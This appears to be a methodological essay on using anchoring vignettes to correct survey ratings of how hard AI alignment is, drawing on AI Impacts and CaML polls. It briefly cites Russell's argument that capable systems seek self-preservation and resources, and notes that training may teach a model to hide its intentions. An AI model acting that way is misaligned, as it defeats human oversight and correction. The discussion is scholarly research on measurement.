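# Anchoring vignettes for comparing ratings of AI alignment difficulty

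## Existing ratings of alignment difficulty and why they are hard to compare

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers have to express that intention in some form, such as a numerical goal or feedback on the system's behaviour, and a system can satisfy what they expressed without doing what they intended. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this is to prevent. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, many people who worked on AI in the 2010s thought humanity might have to solve alignment at the first attempt or go extinct, while some researchers now believe they are most of the way to solving it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress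 in alignment research.

Surveys record opinions about difficulty on ordered scales, for instance from "much easier" to "much harder". The answers are difficult to compare because each respondent decides how hard a problem must be to count as "hard". Survey researchers have addressed this problem with anchoring vignettes, mainly for questions about health and politics. These vignettes are short descriptions of fixed cases, which every respondent rates on the same scale as the question of interest. Since everyone rates the same cases, differences in those ratings measure how differently people use the scale, and an analyst can then remove those differences from the answers to the question of interest.

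### The AI Impacts question of 2023

A large set of difficulty ratings comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 round, 15% of those contacted. All had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues.

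Respondents who were given the alignment questions read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell before answering them. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the full wording. Russell's concern is machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, rather than the possibility that they become conscious. Quality here means how well the actions score on a utility function, a numerical statement of what the system is to achieve. Russell argues that this function may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task. He also argues that a system that controls n variables, but whose objective depends on only k of them, will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one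 of those variables, the outcome may be highly undesirable. In Russell's words, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a delivery system scored only on speed may waste fuel and deprive drivers of sleep.

AI Impacts then asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" The difficulty question received 1,274 answers.

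| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much harder | 21% |
| Harder | 36% |
| As hard | 30% |
| Easier | 10% |
| Much easier | 3% |

Among respondents, 57% rated the problem harder than other problems in AI and 13% rated it easier. These difficulty ratings can't be used as ratings of priority, because respondents were almost evenly split on the value of working on the problem: 31% thought it more valuable than work on other AI problems and 30% thought it less valuable, although 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field.

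These ratings are ordinal, so the answers have an order but no known distances between them. The step from "as hard" to "harder" may be larger or smaller than the step from "harder" to "much harder". Coding the answers 1 to 5 and taking a mean assumes that the steps are equal.

The scale is also relative, and AI Impacts let each respondent decide which "other problems in AI" to compare alignment with. A computer vision specialist may have thought of recognising objects in poor light, while a theorist may have thought of explaining why neural networks generalise. The answer options were short labels that didn't explain what "harder" would involve, unlike the scales that describe levels of alignment difficulty in words.

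It is rather unclear what respondents were rating. Grace and her co-authors called it the alignment problem in the preprint and "a key concern with highly advanced AI" in the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Respondents saw only the words "this problem", after a passage that contains several problems. One person could have rated the difficulty of writing down human values and another the difficulty of stopping a capable system from gathering resources.

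These weaknesses matter most for comparisons over time. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated alignment more difficult than respondents in 2016 did. AI researchers may have come to believe that alignment is harder, but the relative rating would also have risen if other problems in AI had come to look easier and no one's view of alignment had changed. The sample changed too, since AI Impacts drew on two publication venues before 2023 and on six from then on.

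### Later surveys

The 2023 ratings are now dated, since respondents gave them in the autumn of that year, the same year OpenAI released GPT-4. AI Impacts surveyed researchers for its fourth round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives 19,874 invitations, 2,052 replies and 1,580 respondents in the analysis, excluding people AI Impacts had invited by mistake. On the general form of the question, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

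Portfolio gives no result for difficulty. Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology that the survey has used "almost entirely identical questions every year". So the difficulty question probably appeared again in 2024, but this inference provides no number to compare with the 57%.

The closest published figures from the fourth round measure worry, so they cannot replace a difficulty rating. Of the respondents, 46% thought that powerful AI systems with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 43% thought the same of a catastrophe from an AI system whose goals people had set badly. As Grace and colleagues point out about the 2023 version of these items, a scenario may concern someone because it would be especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and the answers do not separate these reasons. Someone could also think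 alignment is very hard but not be worried, if they expected developers to hold back systems they could not align.

Surveys of people closer to alignment research have mostly asked about things other than alignment difficulty. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* draws on about 375 respondents from alignment research and the effective altruism community, and covers demographics, personality traits and views on particular topics. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* polled 59 people in February 2026 who were about to attend a summit on existential security. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with a cluster of ideas, and had asked them to read memos in favour of those ideas before polling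 them. A probability of catastrophe also depends on what companies and governments do, so it is not a rating of alignment difficulty.

*Community polls on alignment controversies II*, run by the research group CaML in July 2026, came closer to the substance of alignment research. A panel of 15 alignment researchers answered first, and then anyone who read the post could. Respondents gave their percentage credence in statements, such as that safety and alignment benchmarks will become useless, rather than grading difficulty. The panels are also mixed. *What is the alignment community thinking*, a report on the 2026 polls, lists 14 researchers, including people at NVIDIA, Amazon and the interpretability company Goodfire, a well-known blogger, and several people from animal-advocacy organisations. No 2025 or 2026 survey of alignment researchers appears to have published a difficulty rating comparable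 with the AI Impacts question.

### Where "hard" begins

Comments under the CaML polls show how much answers can depend on how respondents interpret the questions. One reader wrote that his answers could run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" depending on definitions. Some of his examples concern what a term refers to. He could see "post-AGI", the period after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, as having begun already or as never coming. Others concern a threshold, such as whether a benchmark is "useless" when it has lost 90% of its use, or 99%, or 99.9%. Another reader had to change an answer considerably after learning from a comment what the organisers had meant. The organisers accepted that there might be a trade-off between making questions clearer and getting many people to answer them.

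Anchoring vignettes address the threshold. Suppose each respondent has a *believed difficulty*, d, which is how hard he or she thinks alignment is, on a continuous scale that nobody observes. The respondent turns d into an answer, the *target rating*. Each respondent also has *cut-points*, the levels of d at which he or she moves from one answer to the next. The AI Impacts question has five answers and so four cut-points, c₁ < c₂ < c₃ < c₄. The respondent answers "much easier" if d is below c₁, "easier" if d is between c₁ and c₂, "as hard" between c₂ and c₃, "harder" between c₃ and c₄, and "much harder" above c₄.

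Two hypothetical researchers both believe that the difficulty of alignment is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. One switches from "as hard" to "harder" at 5 and the other at 7, so they choose different answers even though they agree about the difficulty. If the second researcher instead believed the difficulty was 8, and both switched to "much harder" at 9, both would answer "harder" and the published table would not show the two-point gap between their beliefs. Differences in respondents' cut-points are called *differential scale use*, which survey methodologists call differential item functioning, or DIF.

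Nobody has measured AI researchers' cut-points for alignment difficulty, so the size of the problem is unknown, but the way people talk about risk offers some hints. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in an interview for the non-profit Palisade Research, put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10% and considered that absurdly high. TransformerLists Dalrymple's change to 5–8% among the reassuring moves in the field. The two estimates are fairly close, yet one is described as absurdly high and the other as reassuring. This is weak evidence, because Dalrymple's figure is reassuring partly because it used to be 40–50%, and a journalist chose that adjective. Still, two researchers with similar estimates could plausibly choose different words for them on a survey form.

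AI Impacts takes more care over its questions than many survey teams, but its checks do not measure how strictly each respondent uses a rating scale. It had test respondents talk aloud as they took the survey, about what they thought the questions meant and how they arrived at their answers. That can reveal a confusing sentence, but it does not give a cut-point for each person who later takes the survey. The team also gives differently worded versions of some questions to random groups, and the effects can be large. In 2023, respondents put an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away under one format and 34 years away under another. Random assignment makes this a suitable test of wording because it spreads strict and lenient users of a scale evenly over the groups, but for the same reason the test cannot show which respondents are strict and which are lenient.

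Asking for numbers instead of words helps less than one might expect. AI Impacts discusses the worry that respondents with little practice in probabilities write 5% when about 0.01% would better represent their view. Grace and colleagues also cite work by Ezra Karger and co-authors, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when respondents had seen example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers' estimates may vary less, given their quantitative training, but the result is still a warning for anyone adding fixed examples to a survey, because the examples can change the answers as well as help to interpret them.

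### From age to alignment

The political scientist Gary King and his co-authors explain differential scale use with the words "elderly" and "middle-aged". If a survey asked people in two countries with very different life expectancies to describe their own age in such words, a 58-year-old woman might call herself middle-aged in the country where most people live past 80, and another 58-year-old woman might call herself elderly in the country where few reach 65. An analyst who saw only their answers would wrongly conclude that the second woman is older.

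The survey can also include a vignette: "Maria is 55 years old. How would you describe her age?" If respondents in one country call Maria middle-aged and respondents in the other call her elderly, the difference must come from their cut-points, because Maria's age is the same on every form. The analyst can then place each respondent relative to Maria. Both women are 58, a little older than Maria, so the apparent difference between them shrinks or disappears. With several vignettes, at ages such as 30, 45, 55 and 70, the analyst can place people more precisely.

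The exercise is unnecessary for age because a survey can ask for a date of birth, but this also makes age a good illustration, since anyone can check the correction against the truth. Ratings of alignment difficulty can't be checked this way, because nobody can look up how hard a respondent believes alignment to be, and nobody yet knows how hard it will turn out to be.

A survey like that of AI Impacts could use anchoring vignettes by asking respondents to rate a few described problems alongside alignment, using the same five answers from "much easier" to "much harder". A respondent who answers "much harder" for alignment and every vignette may have a low threshold for that answer, whereas one who gives it only for alignment rates alignment as harder than every vignette. This interpretation holds only if each respondent applies the same cut-points to the vignettes as to alignment, and all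 respondents see the same level of difficulty in any given vignette.

Adding vignettes would burden respondents only modestly. AI Impacts already sends most questions to a random 5–50% of respondents to keep the survey short, and it could give vignettes to a random subset of those who receive the difficulty question. But correcting an individual's answer requires vignette ratings from that same person. Vignettes also would not clarify what "this problem" means. If one respondent is rating the specification of human values and another the control of a system that seeks resources, they are answering different questions even if their cut-points are known. A survey would therefore also need a more precise description of alignment.

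As of October 2026, no published survey appears to have used anchoring vignettes to compare ratings of alignment difficulty, or of AI risk more generally.

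## How differing scale use distorts comparisons between optimists and pessimists

Suppose a survey team asks AI researchers for their probability of an AI catastrophe, calls those who give low answers optimists and those who give high answers pessimists, and compares how hard each group rates alignment. If 50% of the pessimists and 31% of the optimists answer "hard" or more, the pessimists may believe alignment is harder, or the groups might have different cut-points, or they might have rated different problems because they mean different things by "alignment".

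The team wanted to measure the difference in beliefs. Anchoring vignettes address the difference in cut-points but do much less about differences in meaning. A respondent's vignette ratings aren't enough to tell which problem they had in mind when rating alignment, although an odd pattern can be a sign that they understood the question differently.

### One difference in beliefs, four possible results

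Suppose believed difficulty is normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 among optimists and 0.5 among pessimists. The groups overlap a lot. If we paired optimists and pessimists at random, the pessimist would believe alignment is harder than the optimist does in 64% of pairs.

Suppose also that everyone in a group has the same cut-point for "hard". The share of the group that answers "hard" or higher is then 1 − Φ(c − μ), where c is the cut-point, μ is the group's mean belief and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. The optimists' cut-point is 0.5, so their share is 1 − Φ(0.5), or 31%. The pessimists' share changes with their cut-point, even if their beliefs stay the same.

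| Pessimists' cut-point | Optimists answering "hard" or more | Pessimists answering "hard" or more | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 50% | Shown |
| 1.0 | 31% | 31% | Hidden |
| 1.5 | 31% | 16% | Reversed |
| 0 | 31% | 69% | Exaggerated |

When both groups have the same cut-point, the gap of 19 percentage points comes from beliefs alone. When the pessimists' cut-point is 1.0, they see more difficulty but also demand more before they call a problem "hard", and the two differences cancel. At 1.5, the pessimists appear more relaxed than the optimists. At 0, the gap doubles to 38 points. These cut-points are invented, but Gary King and his co-authors found a real reversal in Chinese and Mexican respondents' ratings of political influence.

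A larger sample would not help, because the share depends only on c − μ. With more respondents, an analyst could estimate that difference more precisely but still could not estimate c or μ separately. More answer categories help only a little. With five categories, an analyst can estimate four such differences, and from them the distances between cut-points. But the analyst still cannot tell whether one group's cut-points are all higher by the same amount or its members think alignment is easier.

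A vignette can show the analyst that the equal shares of 31% conceal different standards. If every respondent correctly perceives the vignette's difficulty as 0.75, optimists will call it "hard" because it lies above their cut-point of 0.5, but pessimists will not, because their cut-point is 1.0.

### Why the difficulty rating cannot define the groups

Classifying everyone who answers "hard" as a pessimist, instead of asking separately about catastrophe, would make the comparison circular. Pessimists would rate alignment as harder by definition, and respondents' cut-points would partly affect who counted as a pessimist.

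For example, suppose beliefs in a single population are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and half of its members have a cut-point of 0 and the other half a cut-point of 1, regardless of what they believe. Then 50% of the first half and 16% of the second half answer "hard". Of those who answer "hard", 76% have the lower cut-point, compared with 37% of everyone else. If the team classed people as pessimists or optimists by these answers and then used vignettes, it would find that pessimists have lower cut-points, and it might report this as a fact about pessimists when the difference came from how it had grouped people.

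Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, raise a related objection to methods that estimate people's scale use from the same answers they are meant to adjust. Standardising each person's answers, for example, removes real differences along with differences in scale use, because someone who gives high ratings throughout may use the scale generously or may really be happier.

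Grouping people by their stated probability of catastrophe avoids the circularity, but a respondent who likes extreme answers may give both an extreme probability and an extreme difficulty rating. Researchers could instead group people by something that involves no scale, such as whether they work on alignment, though this might separate optimists from pessimists less well.

### Where cut-points may come from

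Nobody has studied where AI researchers' cut-points come from, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects. Cut-points probably depend partly on what a person compares alignment with. AI Impacts leaves this open by asking about "other problems in AI". A researcher who thinks of problems that AI systems have recently solved may set a much lower bar for calling alignment "harder" than one who thinks of problems that have been open for decades.

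*What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, by Heine, Lehman and colleagues, gives experimental evidence of a "reference-group effect", in which people judge themselves against others like them and so answer by the standards of their own culture. Experts on culture agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but comparisons of trait and attitude ratings did not show this. When the researchers manipulated the reference group, the expected difference became larger. They also found larger differences between people of different cultural backgrounds within one country than between people in different countries, which fits the explanation if those within a country compare themselves with the same people. But the effect is still open to question. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, which tests its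 premise on data from two international survey programmes, describes the effect as widely discussed but under-examined.

Polls of the alignment community provide a small piece of evidence. CaML, which ran two rounds in 2026, asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Answers varied more than for any other statement in the community version of the second round, with a standard deviation of 3.1 on a scale from −5 to +5. According to *What is the alignment community thinking*, part of the disagreement may have come from different reference points. People who agreed tended to mean that the subject gets little attention relative to the moral stakes, while people who disagreed tended to mean that it gets more than common-sense views would suggest. Two people could agree on both points and still choose opposite ends of the scale. But CaML inferred this from written comments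 and did not test it.

People who agree on how often current methods would fail could also rate alignment differently because they tolerate different failure rates. One person may call alignment fairly easy because they would accept an assistant that ignores its instructions once in a thousand tasks, while another may call it very hard because they expect a single failure of a very capable system to be catastrophic. This seems plausible, particularly when comparing optimists and pessimists, but it appears to be untested. A survey team could reduce the problem by stating in the question how rare failures must be.

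There is better evidence that some people habitually choose extreme categories. Benjamin and colleagues gave 3,358 US respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 18 "calibration questions" designed to have the same true answer for everyone, to be answered on a scale from 0 to 100. Half were short vignettes on topics such as memory, and half were visual, such as how dark a circle is. Benjamin and colleagues describe each respondent by a "shifter", which moves all the person's ratings up or down, and a "stretcher", which spreads them out or pulls them together around a point near 60. They estimate that 95% of stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6. Leaving aside shifters and random error, if the average respondent rates something 80, a person with a stretcher of 0.4 would rate it 68 and one with a stretcher of 1.6 would rate it 92.

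The habit of spreading out ratings seems to carry over from one topic to another. People who spread out their ratings of circles and lines also tended to do so when rating their own well-being, although the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation was 0.46 when vignettes were used instead of shapes, but respondents may have filled in missing details from their own lives, which would raise it for reasons unrelated to scale use. The habit is also fairly stable, since nearly 90% of the variance in the stretcher persisted over a median of seven weeks, compared with about half of the variance in the shifter.

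On the five-answer difficulty scale, a habit of choosing extreme answers would raise the lowest cut-point and lower the highest one, so people would answer "much easier" or "much harder" for less extreme beliefs. If pessimists had this habit more often than optimists, more of them would answer "much harder" even without a difference in belief. The combined share answering "harder" or "much harder" would not change if the cut-point between "as hard" and "harder" stayed the same. This is a reason to compare the combined share as well as the share answering "much harder".

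### Idiosyncratic differences, groups and individuals

How much differing cut-points distort a comparison between groups depends on whether they differ between the groups on average or only from person to person. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026; first posted in 2025) offers evidence on a related question, whether people treat the steps of a scale as equal. In April 2026, 578 people in the US and 549 in the UK rated their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. They then placed a slider for each possible answer on a line, spacing the sliders to match the distances they had in mind when answering. The two end sliders were fixed, and the others started in random positions. Respondents had to spend at least a minute on the task and show that they understood it by reproducing a given pattern of unequal distances.

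Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unequal spacing with C = SD(Δ)/maxSD(Δ). Δ is the list of gaps between neighbouring answers, as fractions of the whole scale. SD(Δ) is their standard deviation, and maxSD(Δ) is the largest value it can take, which is √(K − 2)/(K − 1) for a scale with K answers. C is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. On a five-answer scale, gaps of 15%, 22%, 28% and 35% give a C of about 0.17.

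The average C was 0.174 among the 883 respondents who passed the checks, after corrections for people who moved the sliders too little and for people who said they wanted equal spacing. About 36% wanted exactly equal spacing, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods, including one that compared people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, gave averages between about 0.12 and 0.24. Demographic characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation between individuals. More educated respondents and those who identified as white had slightly more equal spacing, but Kaiser and Lepinteur concluded that differences between individuals were largely idiosyncratic.

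Kaiser and Lepinteur's results are fairly reassuring for analysts who code ordered answers as 1, 2, 3 and so on. They could reverse the sign of about 60% of the estimates in 73 economics papers on well-being if they allowed any spacing between answers, but only about 25% if they allowed spacing as unequal as their respondents' average. Plausible spacing reversed almost none of the main estimates that were significant at the 5% level. The relative sizes of effects were less robust.

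However, the slider task cannot detect a shift of the whole scale, because every respondent used the same two endpoints. If one researcher has evenly spaced cut-points and another has the same cut-points moved two points higher, both have a C of 0, but they will often give different answers even when they believe alignment is equally difficult. So the finding that spacing is largely idiosyncratic doesn't show that groups have the same cut-points on average.

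Benjamin and colleagues' calibration questions come closer to measuring such shifts. Age, income, employment, marital status, education and religiousness all predicted people's average ratings (the "shifter") or how widely they spread them (the "stretcher"). The shifter had a standard deviation of 7.9 points on the 100-point scale. Demographic characteristics explained only 7% of the variance in the shifter and 14% in the stretcher, so most of the variation was within demographic groups. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, calls the method a major innovation but says the empirical part would benefit from more diverse and reliable samples.

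If cut-points vary between individuals but have the same average among optimists and pessimists, the gap between the groups shrinks, though it keeps the right direction. Suppose that cut-points in both groups are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of beliefs. The share answering "hard" or more is then 36% for optimists and 50% for pessimists. The gap falls from 19 points to 14, which will still be detectable in a large enough sample.

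Comparisons between two individuals are much less reliable under the same assumptions. When an optimist's and a pessimist's beliefs differ by exactly 0.5, the pessimist's cut-point exceeds the optimist's by more than 0.5 in 36% of pairs, and any difference between their answers would then be in the wrong direction. Averaging cannot help because there is only one person on each side. Benjamin and colleagues also advise against using a small number of calibration questions to correct individual answers, because the estimates of each person's scale use are noisy. They correct group averages and correlations instead.

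Group averages can be misleading despite these low percentages. If equal numbers of optimists and pessimists had average cut-points 0.5 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, group membership would explain only about 6% of the variance in cut-points. Yet the same 0.5 difference hides the gap in the example above. Optimism about AI also isn't a demographic characteristic. It may be related to the failures people tolerate and the problems they compare alignment with. Neither study measured this, since both asked members of the public about their well-being.

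### Different ideas of what "alignment" refers to

Even with identical cut-points, two researchers could disagree because they are rating different problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper on competing priorities in AI alignment, argue that any definition has to state what one is aligning and what one is aligning it to. They describe three ideals that give different answers:

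- *Task Reliability* means that an AI system does what people want it to do. Researchers align its measurable behaviour to the intentions of its developers.
- *Social Judiciousness* means that a system doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society. The thing to align is the system as people actually use it, and the standard comes from outside the company that made it.
- *Takeover Avoidance* means that a very capable future system doesn't pursue outcomes that are bad for humans. The thing to align is whatever the system is really optimising for, which it may have reason to hide.

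A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers wished is reliable at its task, but it fails the social standard if it makes people addicted or polarised. The standards can also conflict. Training a model to state fewer falsehoods reduces misinformation, but Jha and colleagues point out that people worried about a takeover may object to it, because it makes the system more competent without making its aims safer. Similarly, training a model to write reasoning that looks harmless may teach it to hide its intentions.

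A researcher might reasonably believe that Task Reliability is easy and Takeover Avoidance very hard. The researcher's difficulty rating would then depend on which problem the word "alignment" brought to mind. If pessimists tend to think of takeover and optimists of reliable assistants, their ratings could differ widely even if they agreed about the difficulty of each problem. Jha and colleagues offer a conceptual argument and did not survey researchers, so they cannot say how common each meaning is. They acknowledge the objection that their claim needs empirical support, but reply that researchers have to separate the concepts before they can measure anything.

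Comments on CaML's polls provide some examples but no measurement. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, June 2026) asked readers how far they agreed with statements such as "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining". Dawn Drescher, who later served on the panel for the second round, replied that people use "AI alignment" very differently. She wrote that people interested in decision theory usually mean something sophisticated about how an AI reasons about its own actions, while others mean that an AI tries to behave roughly like a well-intentioned person. She considered the first good but "very very hard" and the second outright dangerous.

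Miles Tidmarsh, one of the organisers, answered that "robust alignment" was deliberately vague so that people could include their own views about how hard alignment is. This may be acceptable for starting a discussion, but it would be a serious problem in a question about difficulty, because respondents' beliefs would partly determine which problem they were rating.

Two other readers understood "alignment" differently when they responded to the statement that aligning AI to humans will in practice avoid moral catastrophes to animals. Pablo Ariño Fernández disagreed completely. He took alignment to mean that the AI serves the goals of its users and creators, which he considered separate from ending factory farming. Max Clarke wrote that alignment requires a "mechanical understanding of good and bad", and that it would be clear how to apply this to animals. They may well disagree about what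 AI will do, but their answers alone would not show this because they meant different things by alignment.

Vasco Grilo, the reader whose answers to the second round could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on definitions, recommended making the questions precise enough for the forecasting site Metaculus. He said he would otherwise put very little weight on the results. He did not know, for example, whether "animal suffering" includes moving away from a harmful stimulus, though none of his examples was about alignment difficulty. CaML had already added notes defining several terms, including a "useless" benchmark, which it defined as one whose results people should no longer treat as evidence about behaviour outside tests.

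Vignettes can help detect differences in meaning because differing cut-points can't explain why two people rate the same cases in opposite orders. Someone who applies the same cut-points to two cases will never put the one they consider harder in a lower category. Suppose one vignette describes a recommender system that does exactly what its designers want but addicts its users, and another describes a medical chatbot that harms nobody but often ignores its developers' instructions. Asked how hard each system would be to align, a person who thinks of Task Reliability may rate the chatbot as harder, while a person who thinks of Social Judiciousness may rate the recommender as harder.

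A single reversal means little, because people make mistakes. Even when Benjamin and colleagues asked simple calibration questions in sets of three, respondents ranked the items in a set as the researchers did in only 68% of cases. A reversal that is common among pessimists and rare among optimists would be more informative. The absence of reversals would not prove that everyone means the same thing, since two people can rank every vignette alike and still think of different problems when they answer the question about alignment itself.

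## Recoding a rating by its position among the vignettes

Once respondents have rated a set of vignettes, an analyst can correct their target ratings by hand, replacing each one with its position among the same person's vignette ratings. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced this method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. Two researchers who both call alignment "harder" may end up with very different positions if one rated every vignette lower than that and the other rated most of them higher.

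### One question for the target and the vignettes

King and colleagues ask respondents about themselves, for example how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them. They then ask almost the same question about several hypothetical people, with the same answer options, such as five ranging from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

In a survey about alignment, the target would be a research problem rather than the respondent's own situation. Respondents would rate the problem and the vignettes from 1 ("much easier") to 5 ("much harder").

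King and colleagues recommend asking about the target first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a list of frequently asked questions about the method, explains that vignettes shown first would influence the target rating, and that the influence would depend on which vignette the respondent had just read. It also warns that if the vignettes ran from the easiest case to the hardest, some people would put one in each category. The first problem applies to questions about AI, as the effect of example odds on estimates of existential risk showed.

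### The two assumptions

*Response consistency* is the assumption that each respondent uses the same cut-points between answer categories when rating alignment and every vignette. Cut-points may differ between respondents, and a respondent may use different ones for another question, such as one about importance.

King and colleagues give an example of how this assumption could fail. People who feel inferior to the characters in the vignettes might require more influence before crediting themselves with "a lot of say" than before crediting the characters with it. In a survey about alignment, the assumption would fail if a researcher called alignment "harder" because they required near-perfect reliability, but judged the vignettes by a more forgiving standard.

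*Vignette equivalence* is the assumption that all respondents perceive the level described in a vignette in the same way and on the same single dimension, apart from random error unrelated to what the survey is measuring. In King and colleagues' example, the assumption fails because some respondents think a vignette is about influence through elections and others think it is about influence through personal connections. For alignment, it would fail if pessimists thought the problem in a vignette was harder than optimists did. This could easily happen if the vignettes described alignment problems, because the beliefs that make someone pessimistic about alignment in general may also make them pessimistic about the described case.

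Respondents may therefore disagree about how hard a problem must be to count as "hard", but they must agree on what they are rating. King (2007), in *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*, adds that the quantity must exist. If "alignment difficulty" were several quantities with nothing in common, no set of vignettes could put people's ratings of it on one scale.

### The recode

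Let y be a respondent's target rating and z₁, z₂, …, z_J the same person's ratings of J vignettes, numbered from the lowest level to the highest. The researchers choose this order, or adopt the one that respondents most often give, and use it for everybody. The recoded rating, C, is then:

- 1 if y < z₁
- 2 if y = z₁
- 3 if z₁ < y < z₂
- 4 if y = z₂, and so on up to
- 2J + 1 if y > z_J.

With three vignettes, C runs from 1 to 7. Odd values place the target below, between or above the vignettes, and even values mean that the target received the same answer as a vignette. Here are five hypothetical respondents who rated alignment and three vignettes of low, middle and high difficulty:

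| Respondent | Alignment | Low vignette | Middle vignette | High vignette | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cara | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Eli | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 5 |

Ana and Ben both rate alignment 4. Ana's 4 lies between her ratings of the middle and high vignettes, so her C is 5. Ben's 4 lies between his ratings of the low and middle vignettes, so his C is 3. Cara rates alignment 3, lower than Ben does, but her C is 5, higher than his, because she gave the middle vignette a 2 and the high one a 4.

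The analyst doesn't need a statistical model for this, because a respondent with fixed cut-points never gives a lower rating to a problem they believe is harder. If Cara rates alignment above the middle vignette, she must believe it is harder than the problem in that vignette, wherever her cut-points lie. Ben, who rates alignment below the vignette, must believe it is easier. If both perceive the same difficulty in the vignette, Cara believes alignment is harder than Ben does. This ignores random error, which can change the order of two close ratings. The comparison requires no assumptions about the distribution of beliefs or the spacing of cut-points, and no information about who Cara and Ben are.

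To see how their answers could arise, suppose the three vignettes have difficulties of 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ben believes the difficulty of alignment is 4 and has cut-points at 0.5, 1, 3 and 4.5. Cara believes it is 7 and has cut-points at 3, 6, 7.5 and 9. These numbers produce the ratings in the table. The analyst never sees the numbers, but can still tell from the ratings that Cara believes alignment is harder than the middle vignette and Ben believes it is easier.

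C is still an ordinal measure. Ana and Cara have the same value, but one could believe alignment is barely harder than the middle vignette while the other believes it is almost as hard as the high one. The meaning of a C of 5 also depends on the vignettes, so analysts cannot compare it with a C of 5 from a survey that used different ones.

A single respondent also can't reach all seven values, because there are only five possible target ratings. Ana gave the high vignette a 5, the top answer. Even if she had thought alignment was far harder than that vignette, she could only have answered 5, and her C would have been 6. Cara gave the high vignette a 4, so her C could have reached 7. To distinguish among strong pessimists, a survey therefore needs a high vignette that most of them will rate below the maximum, or a scale with more answers.

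### What ties and misordering cost

Dev gave the top answer to alignment and to both the middle and high vignettes. His alignment rating ties with the middle vignette, which gives a C of 4, and with the high vignette, which gives a C of 6, so the analyst can only place him somewhere from 4 to 6. Ben also rated those two vignettes equally, but the tie doesn't make his C ambiguous because he rated alignment below both.

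Eli rated the low vignette as harder than the middle one. His target rating equals his rating of the low vignette, which gives 2, but it also lies between his ratings of the middle and high vignettes, which gives 5. The rule is to include every value from the lowest that fits to the highest, so Eli's C could be 2, 3, 4 or 5, which is more than half of the scale. He may have made a careless mistake, or he may believe that the "low" problem is harder, in which case vignette equivalence fails for him. The analyst cannot tell which is correct from his four answers.

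Wand, King and Lau's software guide, *anchors*, lists all 13 ways a respondent can order a target and two vignettes. Nine give a single value and four give a range. A tie between the vignettes produces a range only if the target is tied with them. If the respondent reverses the vignettes, the result is a range only when the target equals one of them or lies between them. Someone who reverses the vignettes but rates alignment above both still receives the top value. The recode can therefore hide some disagreement about the vignettes, so an analyst should count reversals as well as ranges.

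### When the target and a vignette get the same answer

King and colleagues describe the recoded variable as free of differential scale use. This is true for comparisons like the one between Cara and Ben, who placed alignment on opposite sides of a vignette, but not in general when there are few answer categories. A person can give the same answer to two problems that aren't equally hard if both lie between the same two cut-points, and those cut-points differ from person to person.

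To see the consequence, suppose that the beliefs of the optimists and pessimists in the earlier example now have the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both groups can answer only "hard" or "not hard". As before, the cut-points are 0.5 for optimists and 1.0 for pessimists, and the vignette's difficulty is 0.75, so only optimists call the vignette "hard".

| | C = 1 (below the vignette) | C = 2 (same answer) | C = 3 (above the vignette) |
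|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Pessimists | 0% | 84% | 16% |

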